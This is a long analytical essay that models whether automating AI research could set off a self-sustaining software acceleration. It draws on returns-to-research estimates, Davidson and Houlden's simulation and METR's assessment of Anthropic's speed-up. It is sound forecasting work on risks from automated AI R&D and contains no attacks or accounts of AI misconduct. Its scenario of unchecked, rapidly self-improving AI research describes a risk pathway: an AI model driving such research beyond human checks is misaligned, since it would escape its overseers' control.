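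*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) groups models by market tier. The price of economy models halved every 1.1 years, but flagship prices showed no clear trend because reasoning models cost so much more.

| Source | What it follows | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Token price for a given score | 9-fold to 900-fold, median about 50 |
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* | Cost of a given score on coding tasks | about 64-fold |
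| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same for open models, without hardware gains | about 3-fold |
| Du | Token price of economy models | about 1.9-fold |

Prices can fall without any software progress. Anthropic's serving costs were about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, so it could have made a one-time price cut of more than sixfold by giving up its margin. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove this effect by looking at open models, which carry little markup because any company can host them. On competition mathematics problems, prices fell 11.7-fold a year among all models on the price-performance frontier and 4.7-fold among the open ones.

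Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fall by 30 per cent a year, which leaves about 3.2-fold to 3.3-fold for software. In the Epoch AI estimate they cite, performance per dollar rises by 30 per cent, which is a slightly smaller fall in cost and would leave about 3.5-fold. The 90 per cent intervals are wide, from about 1.4 to 7.9.

The threefold figure is approximate and applies only to open models that were the best value at their release. Among all the open models tested on difficult science questions, prices fell only 1.2-fold a year, and after the hardware correction they rose slightly. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on those questions and 1.7-fold for the lowest. A cheap model may also have been distilled from a larger, more expensive one, and its price does not show what the larger model cost to train.

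If inference research had tripled every year, a 50-fold annual gain would imply an r of about 3.6, and a threefold annual gain would imply an r of 1. The interval from 1.4 to 7.9 would imply an r between 0.3 and 1.9. There are no public figures on how much research went into inference, so these values of r are hypothetical.

### Gains that feed back at once

A laboratory that doubles its inference efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips as soon as it installs the new software. Doubling training efficiency takes longer to help. If the next training run starts two months later, lasts three months and needs a month of testing, the better researchers are ready after six months. The gain may justify the delay, since by the earlier estimate a better model is worth two to four times as many effective researchers. The delay for post-training is probably somewhere in between,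 because a laboratory can update a model it already has.

The immediate effect of an inference gain depends on how much of the research budget goes to running AI researchers. Doubling inference efficiency raises research effort by about 2 per cent if that share is 3 per cent, roughly the earlier estimate for Anthropic in April 2026, and by 41 per cent if it is one half. Laboratories may also spend the savings on more demanding models. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, even as reaching older levels of performance got cheaper.

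Cunningham and colleagues treat training efficiency and inference efficiency as two technologies that improve each other. Suppose that a 1 per cent gain in training efficiency produces better AI researchers, who raise training efficiency by a further 0.6 per cent and inference efficiency by 0.6 per cent. Suppose also that a 1 per cent gain in inference efficiency allows more AI researchers to run, who raise training efficiency by 0.6 per cent and inference efficiency by a further 0.4 per cent. Neither technology could then sustain an acceleration alone, because a 1 per cent gain in either one leads to a further gain of less than 1 per cent in that same technology.

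Together they can make progress accelerate. The 0.6 per cent gain in inference efficiency grows through its own loop to 0.6 / (1 − 0.4), or 1 per cent, which then adds 0.6 per cent to training efficiency. Including the direct gain of 0.6 per cent, the original 1 per cent gain produces a further 1.2 per cent.

The example assumes that training research responds well to extra AI researchers. If 1 per cent more inference efficiency raised training efficiency by only 0.3 per cent, the total would be 0.9 and progress would fade. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that the response is currently weak, because the agents in METR's NanoGPT experiment made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending.

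### How a growth spurt ends

These responses weaken over the course of a growth spurt, when AI systems improve only some parts of the software. Suppose that a developer needs two processes whose compute costs add up. Cost is the inverse of efficiency, so

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Reinforcement learning is a possible example, since the model generates many attempts and the developer then updates the model's parameters. Suppose generation takes 80 per cent of the compute and updating takes 20 per cent, and AI systems can improve only generation. A 1 per cent improvement in generation then raises overall efficiency by 0.8 per cent. As generation becomes more efficient, its share of the compute falls, and so does the effect of improving it further.

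In the table, the loop's strength is generation's share of the compute times 2.4, the assumed strength if generation used all the compute.

| Generation improved by a factor of | Its share of compute | Overall efficiency | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 50% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 4% | 4.8 | 0.1 |

Progress in generation accelerates until generation is about 5.6 times as efficient as at the start, at which point the loop strength drops to 1. Overall progress stops accelerating sooner, because improvements in generation save a smaller part of the total as generation becomes more efficient. With a β of 0.5, overall progress stops accelerating when overall efficiency has risen only about 1.6-fold. Even infinitely efficient generation would raise overall efficiency only fivefold.

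After a hundredfold improvement in generation, updating takes 96 per cent of the compute. If AI systems then learned to improve updating just as well, that loop would start with a strength of about 2.3, and a second spurt could begin. A process can also reach its own limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

### Why work that is cheap to check should speed up first

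Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making inference faster, and least where they are expensive to check, such as designing new architectures. Suppose that a human researcher spends $100 of time on each idea and that one idea in 50 works. A test of faster inference code costs $1, and a test of a new architecture costs $10,000 because it needs a sizeable training run. If AI systems cut the cost of an idea to $1, the cost of each success falls from $5,050 to $100 for inference code, but only from $505,000 to $500,050 for architectures.

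| | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Faster inference code | $5,050 | $100 |
| New architecture | $505,000 | $500,050 |

The cost of a success falls by 98 per cent for inference code and by 1 per cent for architectures. To make architecture research much cheaper, AI systems would have to choose much better ideas or predict the results of large runs from small ones.

AI systems also acquire a skill more easily when their attempts are easy to check. Chan and colleagues point out that recent progress in mathematics and coding has come largely from models that make their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. An agent can practise speeding up code thousands of times a day and get a clear score each time, but it would see the results of very few large training runs.

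Selecting training data falls somewhere between the two. Each candidate selection needs a training run, but the run can be small. However, a selection that helps a small model may do little for a large one, so an agent could collect many apparent gains that disappear in frontier models.

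## Limits to efficiency and changes of paradigm

The efficiency of AI software must have a limit, since no program will ever make a pocket calculator perform as well as an expert. Jones's equation does not include this limit. If λ and β are constant, doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency r times, however advanced the software already is.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli explicitly makes a similar assumption, that elasticities stay the same at every level of technology. Progress accelerates in 49 per cent of his simulated cases. He also notes that researchers can find each idea only once, and that they have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. If r falls as such gains run out, an acceleration could begin and then fade, though r could recover if researchers open up a new kind of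 software.

### How a ceiling lowers r

In the simulation that Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made for Forethought, r falls in a straight line to zero at a ceiling on software:

r after n doublings = r₀ × (1 − n/D)

Here r₀ is the starting value of r, and D is the number of doublings between the start and the ceiling. After half of those doublings, r has halved. Acceleration ends when r falls to 1, after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the D doublings. Software keeps improving after that, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

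The table uses their central estimate of the distance, 11 orders of magnitude. They treat one order of magnitude as a year of AI progress at recent rates. They also assume that software has doubled every three months and supplied half of all progress, so a year of AI progress equals eight software doublings and D is 11 × 8 = 88. The last column uses their median value for how strongly the pace responds to extra AI labour (0.3).

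| Starting r | Share of the distance covered when acceleration ends | Orders of magnitude gained by then | Peak pace, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.8 | 1.3 times |
| 1.7 | 41% | 4.5 | about 6 times |
| 2.5 | 60% | 6.6 | about 70 times |
| 3.6 | 72% | 7.9 | about 800 times |

If r starts at the median of 1.2, the pace of progress rises by at most about a third, but it rises much more if r starts twice as high.

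The straight-line decline is a guess, and Davidson and Houlden say it could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen far from the ceiling if most of the remaining gains need enormous experiments. They might also stay near their present level until the last factor of ten. The logistic curve, which Ord uses as a simple model of growth under a ceiling K, behaves in the second way:

dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/K)

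When efficiency is at 1 per cent of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99 per cent of its original value. With the straight-line decline, r would by then have dropped to 18 per cent of its starting value. Ord suggests the same kind of damping for faster-than-exponential growth. If he is right, the ceiling would hardly affect an acceleration until the software was close to it.

### How far away the ceiling is

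Davidson and Houlden estimate how far AI software is from the limits of efficiency by comparing AI training with human learning. They take the brain to perform about 10^15 calculations a second, or 10^24 over the billion seconds of a person's first 30 years. They suppose that the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 calculations to train, and that each calculation it performs is as useful as one in an expert's brain. Its training is then 10,000 times less efficient than 30 years of human learning, a gap of four orders of magnitude. They widen this estimate to a range of two to six orders of magnitude. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a gap of 100,000 times because it starts from a larger training run.

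Human learning is not the limit either, so they add the gains that a better learner could make over a person:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Learning from far more data | 10 to 100,000 |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
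| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

The low figures multiply to about four orders of magnitude and the high ones to about 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because they suspect that some gains overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) starts from the larger training run and settles on about 12 orders of magnitude, twice the roughly six it allows for better chip technology. It is a research note and includes a warning that its methods are rough.

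The largest entry is based on the Chinchilla study, which implies that a language model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but, at one piece of data a second, takes in only about 10^9 pieces in 30 years. A model trained by the Chinchilla rule could match it with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. But the rule comes from language models, and Davidson and Houlden accept that the best ratio of data to connections could be completely different for a brain. Without this entry, the estimated efficiency gain over human learning would be roughly 3 to 9 orders of magnitude, before any correction for overlap.

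The comparison also counts only computation after birth, leaving out whatever evolution used to shape the newborn brain. The genome holds at most about a billion bits, which limits how much knowledge evolution could pass on, but finding the right bits may have taken a great deal of computation. If so, the brain is a less encouraging guide to what a short research programme could achieve.

Davidson and Houlden measure the distance to the ceiling as the extra capability that a fixed amount of training compute could produce. They think there could be much less room to reduce the compute needed for a fixed capability. Most of the evidence for r comes from measuring such reductions, so the simulation combines an r based mostly on compute savings with a ceiling based on capability gains.

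Davidson and Houlden themselves raise the further objection that gains of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude would be far larger than any on record. For comparison, they cite a hundredfold gain (two orders of magnitude) in three years for training a model like GPT-2.

Software progress might also stop well short of the ultimate ceiling. Ord lists several lower ceilings. Even the best possible neural network may fall far below the best possible use of the same compute, the available training data may lack what some skills require, and the first automated researchers may have flaws that stall the process. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the ultimate ceiling still helps with forecasting. If the plateau is equally likely to come at any doubling, the expected gain is half the number of doublings to the ceiling. With a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, that would be about 5.5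 orders of magnitude.

### Simulating the explosion

Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when a developer replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Computing power then stays constant, and nobody pauses the work to check its safety or its legality. Three inputs matter most:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
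| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Most of the estimates Davidson and Houlden collected for the initial speed-up lie between 10 and 28. One estimate, 21, comes from interviews in which AI researchers guessed that they would work 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems will probably have taken the easiest gains before full automation arrives.

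With the median inputs, the first doubling of software takes three months divided by eight, or about 11 days. After each doubling, the current r sets how much shorter or longer the next one is, and r then drops a little. The second doubling is about 3 per cent shorter than the first. After about 15 doublings, r is below 1 and the doublings start to lengthen. Davidson and Houlden run this calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges, and count how often a given amount of AI progress fits into a year or four months.

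They estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year. About three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. They estimate a chance of about 20 per cent that ten years of progress would fit into one.

To see how much of this comes from r, suppose the pace jumped to its initial speed-up and stayed there until software reached the ceiling. Software supplies half of AI progress, so three years of progress in one year would need a speed-up of at least six. Their distribution gives that a probability of 60 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for their other results.

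| AI progress | Within | Davidson and Houlden's result | With a constant pace after the first jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years or more | 1 year | 18% | 10% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The best-known figure depends almost entirely on the guess about the initial speed-up, because runs in which progress accelerates and runs in which it fades roughly cancel out. The feedback matters much more for extreme outcomes. It doubles the chance of three years' progress in four months and accounts for the entire chance of ten years' progress in that time.

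Davidson and Houlden tested two variants. In the first, developers must retrain their models from scratch, so they use some of each software gain to shorten training runs. This hardly changes the results. In the second, AI systems take over research gradually over five years while computing power is still growing. This variant starts with a higher r (median 1.7) and a more distant ceiling, and it raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32 per cent.

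They describe the exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. They are least sure of the distance to the ceiling. They also assume that extra effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in recent years, which may be too optimistic if developers have to use a lot of compute to produce good training data. Their assumption that computing power stays constant is conservative, because it would probably still be growing.

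Davidson and Houlden also assume smooth trends. They leave out the possibility that superhuman AI discovers a radically new approach, or that the present approach stops working soon after research is automated. They expect this to make their extreme outcomes, good and bad, look less likely than they are. They think 30 years of progress in one year would probably require a major change of paradigm.

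### When a new line of research begins

Bloom and colleagues describe how a single product line can run out of improvements while new lines restart progress. In lighting, for example, nobody could have turned a fluorescent bulb into an LED by improving it. But they found research productivity falling in whole firms as well as in single products, which suggests that new lines have not fully made up for the exhaustion of old ones.

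AI software has had at least three candidates for a new paradigm: deep learning from about 2012, the Transformer from 2017 and reasoning models from 2024. Each could have affected the returns to research in one of three ways.

A change of paradigm could reset the difficulty of improving efficiency. Suppose that difficulty depends on how far efficiency has risen since the current paradigm began. With a β of 0.5, a hundredfold gain within a paradigm cuts the growth rate from a given research effort to a tenth of its starting value. A new paradigm would then immediately make progress ten times as fast for the same effort, and progress would slow in the same way as efficiency rose again.

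A change of paradigm could have raised r. If β fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the growth rate might not jump at all, but each later doubling of efficiency would cut it by 16 per cent instead of 29 per cent.

It could also have been an unusually large discovery from the same research process, in which case neither the difficulty nor r changed. *Estimating Idea Production* treats the 2020 jump in the chess program Stockfish as a rare large draw from a single random process. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho warn that a model without such jumps can give biased exponents. But a model with jumps assumes that λ and β were the same before and after 2020, which is the point in question.

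Progress in language models looks steady in Ho and colleagues' data, with no strong sign of a lasting speed-up after the Transformer arrived. This counts against a large, immediate reset. But the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of training runs, and one big advance can look like a decade of steady progress if its benefits arrive gradually.

Deep learning is harder to judge. Besiroglu observes that software kept pace with hardware both before and after deep learning took off, which suggests continuity. But investment also surged after 2012, so a real reset is hard to distinguish from a steady trend with much more effort behind it.

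Reasoning models are too recent to say firmly whether they are a better paradigm. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and Tadepalli gives a range of four to seven months for the same measure in 2026. Faster growth might come from a better paradigm, more compute or more researchers. Ord points out that much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and that performance may level off where no such answers exist. Reasoning models may therefore have a low ceiling of their own.

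None of this evidence shows that r rose. That would require measuring how quickly progress slows within each paradigm for a given effort, but the paradigms have been too short and the effort data too poor to measure this.

### What an r fitted across a shift measures

Suppose research effort triples every year and r is 0.5 within each paradigm. Researchers then find a new paradigm that immediately makes software 100 times as efficient. The r calculated from growth rates will depend on which years the analyst uses.

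| Period | Rise in effort | Gain in efficiency | Measured r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years within one paradigm | 59,049 | 243 | 0.5 |
| Ten years that include the shift | 59,049 | 24,300 | 0.92 |
| Two years around the shift | 9 | 300 | 2.6 |

The second and third figures combine the returns from improving a known kind of software with the gains from finding a new kind. If automated researchers only refine existing methods, progress would follow the 0.5 figure and fade. If their extra effort brings new paradigms forward as reliably as it brings small improvements, the long-run average, which includes both, is a better basis for a forecast. Measuring that average well would take many paradigm shifts, and AI has had perhaps three.

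New paradigms may depend on hardware as well as research effort. If each one becomes possible only when chips reach a certain power, as may have been true of deep learning, a software-only acceleration would be limited to the returns within the current paradigm.

### Other curves

According to *Estimating Idea Production*, Jones's power law is suitable if exponentially growing effort eventually produces exponentially growing efficiency. This test also helps in choosing units, because a linear series can become exponential after a change of scale. Ord gives the example of chess, where progress is roughly linear in Elo points but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

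What if returns are logarithmic instead? Each doubling of cumulative research would then add a fixed amount to efficiency rather than multiply it:

A = A₀ × (1 + b × ln(K/K₀))

K is cumulative research, and the subscript 0 marks today's values. The value of r measured against cumulative research starts at b and falls in inverse proportion to A. If AI systems do all the research, so that effort is proportional to A, the growth rate of A equals a constant divided by K. Because K keeps rising, progress slows from the first day, however large b is.

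Efficiency has grown much faster than it would on a logarithmic curve. If cumulative research triples every year, efficiency rises only 12-fold in ten years on a logarithmic curve with a b of 1, compared with 59,000-fold under a power law with an r of 1. The measured gain of about 2.7-fold a year compounds to roughly 20,000-fold, much closer to the power law. Logarithmic returns do fit the link between effective compute and many capability scores, but this doesn't by itself prevent acceleration, because a small rise in a score may be worth a large increase in the number of researchers.

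Ord's equation dA/dt = A × log(A) lies between the two. It behaves as if r were decreasing towards 1 without ever reaching it.

A different approach treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. With 100 known techniques there are 4,950 possible pairs, and with 1,000 there are almost 500,000. Researchers would then never run out of ideas, and progress would depend on how many combinations they could test. A new paradigm would restart progress because researchers could combine it with everything already known, as they did when they built reasoning models by applying reinforcement learning to pretrained language models.

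The returns to testing combinations depend on how the gains are distributed. If the share of combinations with a gain above x is x^(−a), so that very large gains are rare but not extremely rare, the best of N combinations gives a gain of about N^(1/a). This is a power law in the number of tests, with a constant r of 1/a.

If the logarithm of the gain follows a bell curve instead, large gains are much rarer, and r declines even if efficiency has no ceiling. An r of 1.4 after a thousand tests would drop to about 0.8 after a billion. Researchers would keep finding better software, but an acceleration that began at 1.4 would eventually fade. A laboratory with records of all its experiments, including the failures, could test which curve fits better by checking whether its largest gains have kept growing in step with the number of tests.

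## How strong the loop is while people still do part of the research

AI systems can strengthen the feedback long before they do all the research. Acceleration sustains itself only if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: r, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used existing data for the first and third numbers, calculated how large the second would have to be, and compared that value with what Anthropic's engineers say about their own work.

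### The fifteen per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues again measure capability C as e raised to the power of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. They assume that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more compute, and they take r as 1. The condition is then

1 × (response of R to C) × 6.5 > 1

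so the response must be above 1/6.5, or 0.154. Each extra index point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Put another way, a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2), and the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

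Cunningham and colleagues also make a longer comparison, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and engineers whom Anthropic surveyed about another 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have required an uplift of nearly twelvefold.

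Two of the inputs could easily be wrong. Engineers reported the increase in their own output, but research also uses compute. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold uplift raises total effort only 1.6-fold. If software improves tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess for all of training, r would be about 2.1 instead of 1.

| Uplift over 16 points | r = 1, uplift applies to all research | r = 1, uplift applies to labour only | r = 2.1, all research | r = 2.1, labour only |
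|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 0.19 | 1.18 | 0.39 |
| 8-fold | 0.84 | 0.28 | 1.77 | 0.59 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, and most of the table supports this. That conclusion fails if r is about 2, the reported fourfold uplift is accurate, and the uplift applies to all research. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

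An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose uplift was 1.5-fold over the first ten points and rose a further 2.7-fold over the last six. The total is still fourfold, but each of the last six points added 16 per cent or more, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect a pattern like this, noting that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

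### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on a single laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026. The work took eleven weeks inside the company and roughly two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Tom Cunningham, who led the calibration paper, also works at METR, so the two sources draw on some of the same thinking.

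METR's main measure is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's finding that scores have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The data include models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026.

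Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR does the analysis, and is 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

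METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, and that other causes mattered a good deal in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9 times Anthropic's old pace, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times that pace without AI's contribution.

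METR also found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop further progress over the following 12 months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

Redaction is the main weakness of the public version. METR says that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can partly check the benchmark trend, but they have to take the 80 per cent figure on trust. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, also report disagreement within METR's team.

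Anthropic's public and private accounts also differed. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said its research was faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

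Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the same day in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had reason to care how investors read the result.

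### What staff say about their own uplift

Self-reported gains have risen quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an early 2026 METR survey in which technical workers reported gains between 1.4-fold and 2-fold, followed by the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That is double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

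Taken at face value, a doubling between two models reaches the threshold only if the models are less than about 4.5 index points apart. If they were eight points apart, the gain would be 9 per cent a point, the same as in the longer comparison. A rough check suggests they were more than 4.5 points apart. If software triples and training compute quadruples every year, the calibration implies a gain of about 16 points a year, or about 31 at 1.9 times that pace. At the faster pace, Anthropic would gain 4.5 points in under two months, whereas staff reported the doubling over a few months. However, AECI may not use quite the same scale as the public index.

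People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a METR trial in spring 2025, described in Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks and could use AI tools on a random selection of them. They thought AI had made them 20 per cent more productive, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but developers may still overestimate their gains. If Anthropic's engineers overstate theirs in the same proportion, their fourfold uplift is about 2.8-fold, or between 6 and 7 per cent a point.

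METR (2026) made a similar complaint in May about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the results gave little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic had framed them, and because well-calibrated answers are known to be hard to get. In its November assessment, METR again called staff self-reports hard to interpret.

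Counts of output avoid that problem but can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If coding took half of an engineer's time and became eight times as fast, the engineer would get only 1.8 times as much done, because the other half would take as long as before. In a note on the eightfold figure, METR says an uplift above 2 is plausible for Anthropic's researchers.

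In September 2026 Anthropic published metrics for following the pace of AI development, including an index of how far Claude has taken over the company's AI research (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). By Anthropic's figures, Claude led 26 per cent of that work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In the post on METR's assessment, Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

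The index cannot be converted directly into research effort. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be much larger if Claude also sped up the remaining 74 per cent, or smaller if people would not otherwise have done the tasks it leads.

### Why acceleration alone does not show a strong loop

Burtsev warns that fast progress does not prove a self-amplifying loop. That warning applies to METR's result, because Anthropic kept adding staff and chips throughout the period.

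If people, experimental compute and training compute all keep growing at their old rates, a loop below the threshold eventually speeds up progress by a constant factor. With a loop strength of 0.5, a gain in capability from those outside inputs leads to a further gain half as large, then one a quarter as large as the original, and so on, for a total of twice the original gain. In general, the long-run pace is the old pace divided by (1 − loop strength).

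| Source | Pace compared with the past | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| METR, lower end of the interval | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 | 0.47 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 9 per cent a point | 2.3 | 0.56 |
| METR, upper end of the interval | 2.8 | 0.64 |

The pace can therefore double even if the loop is only about half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself. At that strength, Anthropic's progress would fade if it stopped adding people and chips. METR's estimate and the calibration agree more closely than their quality justifies, since one comes from benchmark scores and the other from a survey that probably exaggerates.

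The formula assumes that all the acceleration comes from a loop of constant strength and that the pace has settled. With λ and β both at 1, a loop with a strength of 0.56 that switched on suddenly would raise the pace to only about 1.8 times its old level after a year. If Anthropic's pace is still rising because the loop has not yet had its full effect, the true loop strength is higher than 0.47.

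The acceleration could also come from a one-off rise in effort, without any loop. A laboratory might make a single large shift of chips to research, or introduce a tool that makes everyone more productive by a fixed amount. Because training compute did not grow faster, software progress must have sped up by more than capability growth did. If training compute quadruples every year, capability growth at 1.9 times the old rate implies that the pace of software progress roughly tripled, from a threefold gain a year to a nearly thirtyfold one. The table shows how capability growth would develop if a single jump in effort tripled the pace of software progress and effort then returned to its old growth rate.

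| Time since the jump | Pace of capability growth, β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 6 months | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 years | 1.0 | 1.1 |

These figures do not depend on λ, so they are consistent with any value of r. With a β of 0.25, a laboratory could sustain rapid progress for well over a year even if none of that progress fed back into its research.

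Such a jump may have come from research compute or reinforcement learning. Anthropic's spending on research compute rose nearly fivefold in the year to mid-2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete, argues that recent gains came partly from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's share of compute cannot keep rising indefinitely, so the post predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027. However, METR judged that AI's contribution to the acceleration had been growing over time, which a single jump would not explain.

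### Naam's case for a weak loop

In a September 2026 guest essay on the economics blog Noahpinion, the writer and technologist Ramez Naam argued that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its current strength between 0.1 and 0.2. He expects AI to improve very quickly compared with other technologies, but without a sudden explosion.

Part of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records of how often its models finish real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time. Naam estimates that they could complete tasks of about 15 minutes 80 per cent of the time, and that this length did not increase between January and July 2026. On METR's benchmark, the equivalent length was three hours for Mythos Preview, and a rule of thumb from Epoch AI implies about four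 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Naam also notes that Anthropic's automation data show no cases of Claude completing research tasks fully autonomously.

The gap is a good reason not to treat benchmark horizons as a measure of research ability, but it is weaker evidence about how strong the loop is. Naam acknowledges that OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's, and researchers may give better models harder tasks, which would keep the success rate flat while output rose. The loop also doesn't require autonomy, because an assistant that fails without supervision can still raise research effort a great deal if a person saves a day by spending ten minutes correcting it.

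The calibration can produce Naam's range. If labour counts for a third of research effort and r is 1, a fourfold uplift over 16 points gives a loop strength of 0.19, which would have to rise 5.3-fold to reach 1. With a twofold uplift, it would have to rise nearly elevenfold. Naam's estimate is therefore reasonable for someone who discounts the surveys and thinks compute limits most research.

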